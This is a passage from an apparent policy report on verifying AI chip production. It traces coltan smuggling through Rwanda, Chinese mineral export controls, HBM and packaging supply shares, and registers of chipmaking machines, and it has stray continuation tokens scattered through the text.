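Adding up a whole country's trade avoids that problem but gives much rougher numbers. Friedline estimates that Rwanda's mines produced ore containing 400 tonnes of tantalum in 2025. Traders ship the ore as a concentrate, and in the same summary's trade figures Friedline assumes that concentrate is 32 per cent tantalum oxide. The oxide is about 82 per cent tantalum, so each tonne of concentrate holds about 0.26 tonnes of the metal, and Rwanda's output would have come to roughly 1,530 tonnes of concentrate.

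Importers recorded 3,264 tonnes from Rwanda that year, according to ITSCI. The two figures match only if the average concentrate held about 15 per cent oxide, less than half the assumed grade. If the assumed grade is right, more than 1,700 tonnes came from somewhere other than Rwandan mines. Investigators believe smugglers bring in a similar amount from Congo, which gives this result some support. However, the mine figure is an estimate, and some of the ore may have been mined a year or more before it arrived.

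Even a much better balance would only show that something was wrong, without identifying the sack, trader or mine involved. North Korea's plutonium accounts had the same limit.

A verifier has to distrust mine production figures that look too high as well as ones that look too low. Nuclear inspectors worry that a state hiding a weapons programme will report less material than it has, but a state laundering smuggled ore has to report more than it mines so that the smuggled ore can pass as domestic output. Global Witness says that Rwanda's development board has declared output of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores together, and that the UN's experts found this contradicted by Rwanda's own statistics institute, independent geologists and ITSCI's records.

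Importers' figures are also incomplete. ITSCI notes in a separate statement on Rwanda's trade that some countries don't declare their tungsten imports, for national security reasons.

### Reading the ore itself

Geochemical fingerprinting is the only method here that tests the ore instead of the paperwork. Deposits differ in their trace elements and mix of minerals, so a laboratory can compare a suspect shipment with samples known to come from the claimed mine and judge whether that origin is plausible. This can expose a false tag, provided that the laboratory has good reference samples and the trader hasn't blended ores from several places.

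Germany spent millions of dollars developing such a test, called the analytical fingerprint, for central African ores. According to an expert whom Global Witness interviewed, Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the test and has questioned its reliability, so it has never served its intended purpose. Global Witness describes the test as widely accepted and very precise, but gives no error rate. Two trading companies that it accuses of buying ore from a rebel-held area also cite fingerprinting, as proof of their innocence. Without the error rates and the test results, neither side's appeal to the method is strong evidence.

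The same test for false labels can be excellent in one trade and nearly useless in another, depending on how common false labelling is. Suppose a laboratory catches 90 per cent of falsely labelled shipments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If 400 shipments out of 1,000 are false, it flags 360 of those and 30 honest ones, so 92 per cent of its flags are right. If only 10 out of 1,000 are false, it flags 9 of them and about 50 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. Even a mediocre test would therefore be useful where false labelling is widespread, as in Rwanda's trade, but where it is rare, a verifier would need a far better test or would have to treat each flag as a reason to investigate further.

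Simpler laboratory tests can also raise suspicion. Exporters usually have coltan assayed for grade before shipping it. Global Witness saw one sample from Rwanda graded at over 41 per cent tantalum, well above what the country's ore normally contains. The assay company said it couldn't comment.

### What the rules require of companies

The schemes exist largely because of three sets of rules, all of which rely on companies to check their own suppliers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew up its due diligence guidance in 2010 and consulted Global Witness, among others. The guidance has five steps: set up systems to manage the supply chain, identify the risks, act on them, have independent auditors check key points such as smelters, and report publicly. A company should stop buying from a supplier immediately if there is a reasonable risk that the supplier is linked to armed conflict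 or serious abuses. If the risk is less serious and the company can reduce it, the guidance encourages the company to keep buying while it does so, because boycotts hurt people who depend on mining for their living.

The American rule comes from a 2010 law, the Dodd-Frank Act, and covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Companies listed on US markets that need these minerals for their products have to look into where they come from and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule requires only these checks and reports, though ITSCI points out that many people think it also requires companies to buy conflict-free minerals. Some of the reports are getting less informative. Global Witness found that Apple and some other companies stopped listing their smelters in 2024.

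The European Union's regulation covers the same four minerals and puts the duty on importers. In 2025 the EU recognised the Responsible Minerals Initiative's smelter audits, so an importer that relies on them can claim to have met its obligations. This gives the audits more weight than their own standard does, since the standard includes a disclaimer, quoted by ITSCI, that the process does not establish whether a smelter's material is conflict-free.

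The American and European rules do not cover gallium, germanium, quartz or rare earths. None of the three sets of rules requires anyone to report where the rest of a mine's output went.

### How ore from Rubaya reached the smelters

The mines around Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo, supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. In late 2023 M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda's army, took the main roads around the town. ITSCI stopped tagging ore there that December. In April 2024 the rebels captured the mines. From then on, no ore from Rubaya could properly enter a supply chain that followed the OECD guidance.

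According to Global Witness, traders kept moving the ore, paying $4 a kilo to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government and showing the receipt at roadblocks and at the border. At first, much of the coltan crossed at lightly watched places. After M23 took the city of Goma in January 2025, the coltan went through the main crossing, where investigators watched Rwandan officials record the loads. Traders then took most of it to Kigali, Rwanda's capital, where it was often mixed with Rwandan ore.

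The tags gave the coltan its new origin. Four traders told Global Witness that their Rubaya coltan was tagged under ITSCI after they sold it to exporters in the scheme. Only officials of Rwanda's mining board should attach the tags, but in at least two cases the buyers had done it themselves. One smuggler said he could phone the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. Another trader picked up his tags on the Congolese side of the border. ITSCI replied that Rwandan officials do not get unlimited tags, and that in 2025 it recorded 184 incidents involving implausible quantities or misused tags, 44 of them in its most serious category. ITSCI was defending its controls, but the number of incidents also shows how often those controls were under strain.

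The amount of ore that took this route is disputed. UN experts who monitor the conflict put it at more than 120 tonnes a month between May and October 2024, or over 720 tonnes. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) gives the experts' figure for that year as at least 150 tonnes, and quotes them calling it the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply on record. The two figures are compatible only if the 150 tonnes is a minimum. ITSCI doubted the higher figure because its tagged exports of Rwandan tantalum ore had risen by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness answered that smuggling was already heavy before M23 arrived, so the rise in exports understates the total amount smuggled.

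ITSCI's own data suggest another answer. The changes it reports imply that importers recorded about 2,900 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2024, while the scheme tagged about 2,350, leaving some 550 tonnes without ITSCI tags. In 2025, tagged exports fell by 13 per cent while recorded imports rose, and the gap grew to 1,226 tonnes. ITSCI concludes that its scheme can't be responsible for the growth. That seems fair for 2025 but is less convincing for 2024, because nearly all the coltan Rwanda officially exported that year had ITSCI tags.

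ITSCI recorded 6,646 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten exports combined in 2025, against 13,295 tonnes in the central bank's figures. Its coverage, the share of the relevant items that a method can reach at all, was therefore about half. Even if every tag had been accurate, the scheme would have given a verifier no information about the other half.

Suspending exporters seems to have hidden some of the trade. ITSCI suspended several, and three switched to a rival programme, Better Mining, which denies having tagged any coltan linked to the conflict. Sunrise Metal Company stopped exporting after ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. At exactly that time, a new company with the same address on its corporate papers began shipping to three of Sunrise's old customers. Global Witness infers that the new company took over Sunrise's business. Neither company replied to Global Witness's questions.

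The ore travelled from Kigali through the ports of Dar es Salaam and Mombasa, mostly via trading companies in the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and Luxembourg. The eight smelters that handled most of it all passed their audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness believes that at least four probably processed conflict coltan, though the audit reports for two of the eight recorded no purchases from high-risk areas. The four smelters it names either deny this or say their checks found no link to the conflict.

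Nvidia is among the companies that list some of these smelters in their supply chains. Such listings establish only that the supply chains have a smelter in common. Nobody can tell whether the tantalum in a given AI server came from Rubaya, because smelting destroys the evidence of where the ore was mined.

ITSCI's most serious complaint is that the investigation identifies no specific shipment that paid for the war. The investigation relies on traders' accounts, most of them anonymous, on undercover approaches to exporters and on customs data. This may well be too little to justify punishing a particular company, but it is much stronger as evidence that the system leaks. A mine accident has since added to that evidence. On 28 January 2026 a mine at Rubaya collapsed, killing more than 200 people. The ore stopped moving, and the price of coltan in Rwanda rose 10 per cent in a week, according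 to Argus (2026), a commodity price agency. Rwanda's market would probably not have reacted so fast if all its coltan came from Rwanda. The Rwandan government denies exploiting Congo's minerals, according to iNFOnews' *UN experts say Rwanda supported rebels in Congo and smuggled minerals*.

Comparing each mine's production with every exporter's purchases would do much to settle the matter, but Rwanda doesn't publish production figures by mine. ITSCI has detailed data but declined to share it, saying that the OECD guidance protects its confidentiality. Chipmakers would also claim confidentiality for their yield data.

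Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan while M23 holds the mines, unless they check each lot's origin and grade directly before export. ITSCI calls this the kind of blanket boycott the guidance was meant to prevent. A boycott also makes a verifier's job harder because it pushes trade towards buyers who answer fewer questions. American imports of tantalum ore from Congo and Rwanda have dropped to nothing in the past two years, while Chinese imports from Rwanda rose from 1,571 tonnes in 2023 to 2,865 in 2025, according to Argus.

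### China's export controls and the detours around them

Export controls come closer to the verifier's problem, because a government that bans a sale has to worry about where the material ends up. China began licensing exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023 and restricted antimony, a metal used mostly in flame retardants and batteries, a year later. In December 2024 it banned all exports of the three to the United States. If the ban had worked and nobody else had stepped in, American imports should have fallen sharply in 2025. Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, and the survey's summaries for the other two metals give estimates for that year:

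| US imports | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg |
| Germanium metal | 21,000 kg | 7,000 kg |
| Germanium dioxide | 11,000 kg | 17,000 kg |
| Antimony oxide | 24,000 tonnes | 39,000 tonnes |

Gallium is the most suggestive case. The only primary producers outside China in 2025 were Japan, with about 3,000 kg, and Russia, with about 6,000 kg. If the United States had bought everything they made, it would still have needed another 16,000 kg. Some of that could be Chinese gallium that passed through a third country, but it could also include old stocks, metal recovered from factory scrap, or purchases made after China lifted the ban in November 2025. The totals don't distinguish between these sources.

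Antimony shows a similar pattern, but with more possible innocent explanations. China had supplied 66 per cent of American antimony oxide in the four years to 2024, yet imports rose by more than 60 per cent in the first full year of the ban. The price of the metal more than doubled in 2025, which would have rewarded anyone who could get around the ban, but also smelters elsewhere that could buy ore from Russia or Tajikistan, both large producers.

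The ban seems to have worked for germanium metal. Chinese exports to the whole world fell from 36,656 kg in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 kg in the same months of 2025. Just over half of the 2025 amount went to Belgium and Germany, which had long sold germanium metal to the United States, so some could have reached the United States through them, but at most about 3,900 kg. Tolcin attributes the rise in germanium dioxide to American buyers stocking up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods.

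Customs records are poor evidence of a mineral's detours through other countries, because the country they list is often just the last place that handled or processed the material. The United Arab Emirates supplied 5 per cent of American tantalum ore imports between 2021 and 2024, although it isn't in Friedline's table of producing countries. An inspector would need the trader's purchase records to trace the ore further back.

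Some of the controls are on hold. China suspended the gallium ban for one year, and Asian Metal's *Antimony Industry Annual Report 2025* records that it released germanium and antimony at the same time. In July 2026, a mining trade magazine still described the antimony suspension as temporary (Langford, 2026). China tightened its controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and left them in force, though it has begun giving selected exporters general licences. It added controls on five more that October, then suspended the new controls for a year in November. On the announced terms, the suspensions end in November 2026. Separate controls on some tungsten products date from February 2025. Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, links these controls and higher American tariffs to a doubling of the tungsten price in 2025.

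Export licensing could produce the kind of record that mineral tracing lacks. China produces 99 per cent of primary gallium, so its licence files would cover nearly all of the new metal that legally crosses a border. To trace metal that stays in China, a verifier would also need the refineries' production and sales books, which the Chinese government would have to agree to open.

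## Which purchased inputs point to AI chip production

How strongly a purchase points to AI chip production depends on the input's specificity, the share of it that ends up in AI chips. Most gallium goes into other products, so a verifier would learn little about AI chips from even a complete record of gallium sales. An unreported buyer is probably making AI chips if 90 per cent of the material goes into them, but almost certainly making something else if the share is 0.1 per cent. Specificity is close to zero for silicon, low for most of what a fab buys, and above 90 per cent for advanced packaging and HBM.

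### Silicon and other elements

At 38 good dies per wafer, a million H100-sized dies need about 26,000 wafers. Each wafer weighs about 128 g, so the million dies need about 3.4 tonnes of silicon. Thunder Said Energy, a research consultancy, estimates world polysilicon production in 2025 at 1.4 million tonnes, or 3.4 tonnes about every 77 seconds.

Nobody measures world polysilicon output closely enough to notice such an amount missing. MarketPublishers' *Global Polysilicon Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* gives 1.3 to 1.5 million tonnes for the same year. The gap between those two figures is nearly 60,000 times what the million dies need. Schnebele's *Silicon* (2026) estimates that the world outside the United States made 4.6 million tonnes of silicon metal, the raw material for polysilicon.

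Looking only at chip-grade polysilicon helps a little, but the million dies would still take only about 0.01 per cent of the 33,500 tonnes that the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast for 2025. A verifier would also need a reliable list of sellers, and the published lists disagree. The association gives Wacker and Hemlock alone a three-quarters share, while MarketPublishers' *Global Polysilicon for Electronics Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* gives those two and three other companies together about 70 per cent.

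A state could also refine its own chip-grade polysilicon. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study that Wacker commissioned, describes the chip-grade process as a slower and stricter version of the solar one. It takes five rounds of distillation instead of three, and the silicon grows at about 1 mm an hour instead of 1.9. The limit for some impurities in solar material is 10 to 17 times the limit for the lowest chip grade. But a country with a large solar industry would already have most of the equipment and could set aside a small line for chip-grade material.

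Electricity use would not reveal that line. One of the study's estimates is 110 kWh per kilogram of chip-grade polysilicon, compared with 60 for solar-grade. At that rate, making 3.4 tonnes in a year would take 374,000 kWh, an average draw of only about 43 kilowatts.

The other elements in an AI chip are no more promising. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025) reports a laboratory analysis that found 32 elements in an Nvidia A100, the model before the H100. Copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel made up most of the mass, and all five have enormous markets in other industries. Tantalum has a much smaller market, but a million chips would have to contain 25 grams each to use 1 per cent of the 2,500 tonnes mined in 2025. That seems far too much for a part made mostly of other metals.

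### What a fab has to keep buying

Few enough companies make blank wafers that a verifier could ask all of them for their customer lists. A buyer that matched no declared fab would be worth a visit. However, fabs making memory, camera sensors and car chips also buy 300 mm wafers. A hidden plant could also stay off the lists by getting its wafers through a declared fab. A declared fab running 50,000 wafers a month could supply a hidden plant with 1,000 a month by ordering 2 per cent extra. Fabs use plain wafers to test their machines, so the declared fab could attribute the extra order to testing.

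Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats the wafer before printing, has similar limits as an indicator. Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical, make most of the advanced kinds. Resist for extreme ultraviolet light is the most specific, because only fabs with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines can use it, but those fabs also make phone processors. SMIC has none of these machines and prints its finest layers with older ones, so sales of this resist would not reflect its output.

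The amounts of resist involved are also small. If a chip has 60 printed layers and each takes 2 ml of resist per wafer, both figures chosen for illustration, a plant finishing 1,000 wafers a month needs 120 litres a month. Resist usually keeps for only months, which helps the verifier. A state could not buy a decade's supply before signing an agreement, so a hidden plant would have to keep ordering it or make its own.

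Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, so a finished mask shows what the fab intends to make. The H100's die nearly fills the 858 mm² that a standard machine can print in one exposure, and an engineer could tell its rows of repeated cores from the layout of a phone chip. Sales records are less useful than the masks because the biggest chipmakers make their own most advanced masks and buy only blank plates, which have no pattern to identify. Most blanks for extreme ultraviolet light come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC. One set of masks can also print thousands of wafers, so even a complete record of mask sales would not show how many chips a fab had made.

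Specialty gases come from industrial suppliers such as Linde and Air Liquide and from smaller firms in Japan, South Korea and China. Fabs use nitrogen trifluoride to clean their machines, but so do flat-screen factories. The second factory in the imaginary country, registered as a power electronics maker, would have an ordinary reason to buy most of its gases.

Records of these purchases could therefore help a verifier find an undeclared chip factory, but someone would still have to find out what it makes.

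### Epoch AI's estimates for memory and packaging

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the 2025 supply of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value. By the same estimate, they took only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers (those made on 3 to 5 nm processes).

Companies do not publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimated them from other figures, starting with total supply. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer. Epoch AI's methodology gives $10.08 billion of revenue from the 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025, or 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each. Scaling that up for TSMC's share of capacity gives the world total of 640,000.

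Epoch AI estimated the size of the HBM market by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. A supplier with $2 billion in sales and a fifth of the market would imply a $10 billion market. For CoWoS, Epoch AI took analysts' estimates of year-end capacity and assumed steady growth between them.

Then it estimated demand from the number of chips each designer had made, including those still in stock or half finished. The calculation for memory is:

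HBM used = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Dividing demand by supply gives the share. Prices, yields and manufacturing delays are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

The table lists these results beside the figures for silicon. The polysilicon rows are based on 12 per cent of the advanced wafers at 128 g each, or about 50 tonnes.

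| Input | World supply, 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| All polysilicon | 1.4 million tonnes | About 0.004% |
| Chip-grade polysilicon | 33,500 tonnes | About 0.15% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

The polysilicon rows leave out the silicon in memory and packaging. Including it would raise the shares, but they would still be low. The last three rows cover years shifted slightly to match the months when the 2025 chips were using each component. Epoch AI's methodology gives somewhat different shares of about 90 per cent for HBM, 87 per cent for CoWoS and 10 per cent for logic.

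Outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of the HBM market in 2025 at 68 per cent, and Epoch AI estimated it at 69. The agreement is encouraging but may partly reflect shared sources, since all the analysts depend on what a few companies disclose.

### How much an unexplained batch would prove

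An unexplained shipment of HBM is much stronger evidence of AI chip production than an unexplained batch of logic wafers. The wafers most likely hold phone or computer processors. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers together. HBM has few buyers outside AI, and the 90 per cent figure probably understates the share that goes into AI chips, because the remaining tenth includes memory for chips that Epoch AI does not track, such as those from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and Cambricon.

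HBM records can also set an upper limit on how many chips a state could have hidden. Suppose a country declares a million AI chips with eight HBM stacks each, and 97 per cent of assembled packages work. Its factories would have used about 8.25 million stacks. If suppliers' records show they delivered 10 million, the remaining 1.75 million would be enough for more than 210,000 undeclared chips.

These shares mainly reflect TSMC and its American customers, and they could be quite different elsewhere. A country with little advanced capacity might reserve most of it for AI, so an unexplained logic wafer from one of its fabs would be much more suspicious than the world average implies. The shares will also change over time. If makers of ordinary computers began using HBM, buying it would point less specifically to AI chip production.

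A violator that knew inspectors were watching HBM could stockpile it first. It could also redesign its chips to use ordinary memory, which sells in such large quantities that the purchases would hardly stand out. Ordinary memory is slower, so the chips would perform worse, but the loss might be acceptable for some uses.

### Testing HBM sales as an early warning

Despite these weaknesses, there are two reasons to watch inputs as well as finished chips. First, inputs give early warning. HBM goes into a package about eight weeks before the finished chip ships, so a verifier who sees the HBM sale has at least two months to ask questions. Second, verifiers can check chipmakers' declarations against suppliers' records. To under-report its output undetected, a chipmaker would need its memory supplier to under-report sales by a matching amount.

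Epoch AI could not attribute 36 per cent of the HBM from the fourth quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four American designers. It links this to reports that Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the American controls of that December, including 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly shipped that month. If each stack held 16 GB and sold for $12 to $15 a gigabyte, the shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. They could supply 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips, which use four such stacks each.

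Epoch AI argues that such a large unattributed share would be surprising if it were only model noise. The share alone is weak evidence, though, because the four designers took 64 to 68 per cent of HBM throughout 2024, which left at least 32 per cent unattributed in every quarter. The dollar figures are more persuasive. The unattributed amount was at most about $1.8 billion in the third quarter, so it grew by roughly $1 billion in the fourth. It then fell to about $940 million, or 15 per cent of supply, in the first quarter of 2025, when the controls were in force.

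Epoch AI published this outside estimate in 2026, more than a year after the stacks had shipped, which was far too late to be a warning. Samsung's sales records would have shown the buyers at once. To get any warning, a verifier would need suppliers' records as sales happen.

Outside estimates would also miss a smaller buyer. In the last quarter of 2025 the HBM market was worth about $11.2 billion, so 1 per cent of it was about $112 million. At $15 a gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for about 93,000 H100s, which have 80 GB each. Newer memory may cost more, which would reduce the number, but an error of 1 per cent in Epoch AI's estimate could still equal the memory for tens of thousands of chips.

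Comparing input purchases with chip sales can also raise false alarms. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI used. A verifier comparing memory purchases with chip sales would have counted the HBM in those chips as missing. Unused packaging capacity can mislead in a similar way. The unattributed share of CoWoS rose from 1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 17 per cent in the second, probably in large part because TSMC was adding capacity faster than the designers could fill it. The verifier would need inventory and production records as well as sales records to distinguish unsold stock or an idle packaging line from a hidden customer.

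Uncertainty about yield remains even with good records. In the example above, an inspector who knew only that packaging yields were between 95 and 99 per cent could not tell whether the declared chips had used 8.08 million memory stacks or 8.42 million, a difference of enough memory for about 40,000 chips.

### China's HBM in late 2026

Outside China, few companies sell HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to Counterpoint Research figures that The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reprints from Reuters. The three companies' sales records would cover nearly all HBM sold worldwide, but not what happened to it after the first sale.

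Chinese chipmakers have increasingly turned to unofficial channels for HBM, where it can cost several times more, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters had also found that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose. A sudden fall in the unofficial HBM price might therefore indicate a new source, although lawful production inside China could have the same effect.

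That production is beginning. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary memory in computers and servers), has sent several Chinese AI chip designers samples of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM. In October 2026, it expected to start limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* raises the possibility of mass production in 2027.

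CXMT's yields are reportedly only 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. If CXMT's yields rose to 70 per cent, it could make between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much usable HBM from the same number of wafers. A verifier counting its wafers or the chemicals it bought would not detect the increase.

The dies in HBM are DRAM, so CXMT could make them in its existing factories. It already had 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it could move some of its DRAM capacity to HBM without buying much more silicon or resist. The equipment for stacking the dies and the customers for the finished stacks would be better evidence of HBM production.

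Huawei sells AI chips with memory it describes as its own HBM, but Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei has not named a source for it and that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. An unnamed factory may be making the memory in small numbers, or Huawei may be using foreign parts in some form; public information does not show which. A verifier would want to trace the HBM stacks back from the finished chips, because a list of known HBM makers could omit Huawei's supplier.

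Huawei is also working on memory that bonds five whole wafers directly together. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* describes a paper on the design, due at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. Conventional HBM connects its layers with tiny bumps and vertical wires through the silicon, so rules that defined HBM by that construction might not cover Huawei's version. A definition based on how fast the memory passes data to the processor would be harder to design around. So far only the paper's title is public, and nobody outside Huawei knows whether the company can mass-produce the design.

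Huawei still seems to need foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix for a substantial proportion of its memory, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026). Because US export controls now bar those sales, the memory would have to come from old stock or unofficial sellers. World Journal describes China's stock of foreign HBM as shrinking.

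The 960DT's memory capacity suggests which stock its HBM came from. The chip has up to 288 GB, which would take 18 of the 16 GB stacks that Epoch AI thinks Samsung shipped in December 2024, whereas the 910B has room for only four stacks. If both reports are right, Huawei must have newer foreign HBM, either from a separate stockpile or from purchases made since the controls began.

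## Undeclared chip factories and the machines they need

A verifier could count the machines that process wafers, much as inspectors counted centrifuge rotors in Iran. A hidden fab needs a full set of these machines, and only a few companies can make the most demanding kinds. The machines also stay in place for years, whereas a factory uses up its wafers, chemicals and memory, so a verifier who tracks those purchases has to catch every one as it happens.

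### Keeping accounts of machines

A machine account would start with a register of every critical machine's serial number, model, owner and address. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the obvious first entries. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts their price at about $250 million each and the weight of the most advanced ones at 180 tonnes. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer in China, so a verifier who found an EUV machine working there would know it had been smuggled in or built by a Chinese maker.

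A register of EUV machines alone would miss a lot, because fabs can also make AI chips with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light of a longer wavelength through a thin layer of water. There are many more of these than EUV machines, and even a careful register would miss some. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 lithography machines a year, compared with five from Chinese makers. At that rate, ASML would ship 1,300 in a decade, and a register that was 99 per cent complete would leave out 13.

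Even one missing lithography machine could matter, because a small plant needs very few. Suppose a chip has 60 printed layers, and a fab without EUV has to expose the ten finest layers four times each. Every wafer then needs 90 passes through a lithography machine, or 90,000 passes a month for the 1,000-wafer plant imagined earlier. A machine that prints 200 wafers an hour for 500 hours a month can do 100,000. These figures are illustrative, and a real fab would want several machines of different kinds so that one breakdown didn't stop production.

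Suppliers' sales records would reveal machines that an owner never declared. If a country reported 40 immersion machines and suppliers had shipped it 45, it would have to explain the other five. But sales records cover only the first buyer. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment for sale in China on Alibaba's auction site as recently as October 2025, and its sources said intermediary companies sometimes mask the real buyer of second-hand parts. Owners would therefore have to report every resale and prove that they had destroyed any machine they claimed to have scrapped.

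Service records would reveal a machine running at the wrong address, or one that its owner had reported as idle. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) note in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, that all advanced chipmaking machines send some operating data back to their makers. They also think that if the United States blocked foreign sales and servicing, China's existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, if they could run at all. A hidden fab would also need someone to supply and service its machines.

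Chinese and American law both limit the use of service records. Chinese security law stops American companies from sharing the machines' data with foreign parties, and American law bars US citizens and companies from servicing machines in restricted fabs. Cutting off service helps export control by slowing a fab down, but it makes verification harder by removing the engineers who know which machines are there and how hard they run, so a verifier might well prefer that ASML keep servicing all its machines.

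Orders for spare parts would give a rougher check on the total number of machines. Suppose each machine needs two of a certain part a year. If a country declares 20 machines but orders 50 of the parts in a year, the extra ten would be enough for five more machines. The country might instead be stockpiling parts or running its declared machines unusually hard. Patel and colleagues think fewer than 100 components would be worth controlling, including EUV optics, the stages that hold masks in position and the radio-frequency generators that power plasma machines.

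Finally, a verifier has to check that a machine stays where its owner installed it. Patel and colleagues describe how a buyer could have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab, restricted or not. They recommend repeating checks regularly instead of checking only at installation. With yearly visits, a machine could still be used elsewhere for up to a year, so a verifier would want seals, cameras or the machine's own logs to cover the time between visits.

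A running register of chipmaking machines has had little attention in recent proposals, although Baker's hypothetical treaty would have states declare their machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories. Two of the proposals include export controls on fab equipment and three include fab inspections, but none of the categories is a register of the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking the machines would help.

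### SMIC's wafer bridge and Huawei's neighbours

Patel and colleagues published their report in October 2024, and some of the rules they criticised have since changed. At the time, American controls relied heavily on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. An unlisted fab that claimed to make older kinds of chips could import any machine except a few of the most advanced.

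SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had two fabs connected by an automated overhead track. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The other ran older processes and could import machines freely. Patel and colleagues considered the two buildings effectively one fab because wafers could travel between them on the track without leaving a cleanroom. They give no record of which wafers crossed, but the inference is reasonable because a company has little reason to build such a link and leave it idle.

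Other unlisted firms had sites next to listed chipmakers. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up working with gallium nitride, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW. Gallium nitride is a material for power electronics, so Pengjin resembles the second factory in the imaginary country. Shenzhen Pensun had a new fab beside one of SMIC's.

Patel and colleagues placed several of these firms in a network that Huawei controlled with state support. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27 per cent in a year, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost nothing in 2022. The total depends on which firms count as Huawei's, and Patel and colleagues were arguing for tighter controls, so the figure is only a rough guide. Half that amount would still be nearly twice the $2 billion they give as the price of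 a fab for older chips.

The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT escaped a rule without changing its process. The 2022 controls covered its advanced memory, but in 2023 the American government changed how it calculated the size of a memory cell's features, which put the same process a nanometre or two on the permitted side of the limit. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. A verifier who relied on process names would have the same problem, whereas serial numbers are harder to reinterpret.

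### What the rules have changed since

The American government closed some of these gaps within weeks. Its December 2024 package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to the law firm Thompson Hine, and put 140 more names on the list. It also addressed the wafer bridge. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), if a customer's building is physically connected to a fab making advanced chips, the seller must treat the two as one facility unless the government clears the sale in an advisory opinion. This rule may not cover Pengjin, which was across a street from its neighbour.

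A January 2025 rule addressed chips that other companies were making for Huawei. Patel and colleagues had reported that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC by ordering through other design firms. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that fabs and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process or finer is a controlled data-centre chip, though this presumption can be overcome in three ways. Patel and colleagues had wanted the same approach for machines, with every import presumed to be for restricted purposes until the buyer proved otherwise.

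In September 2025 the US government issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any unlisted foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Six weeks later, the government suspended the rule as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* notes that the rule returns the next day unless the government extends the suspension.

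Even if the rule were in force, it would miss some companies, because one company can direct another without owning half of it. Some of the firms that investigators link to Huawei have other owners on paper. A register based on machines would include a critical machine regardless of who owned the building it was in.

### Machines made in China

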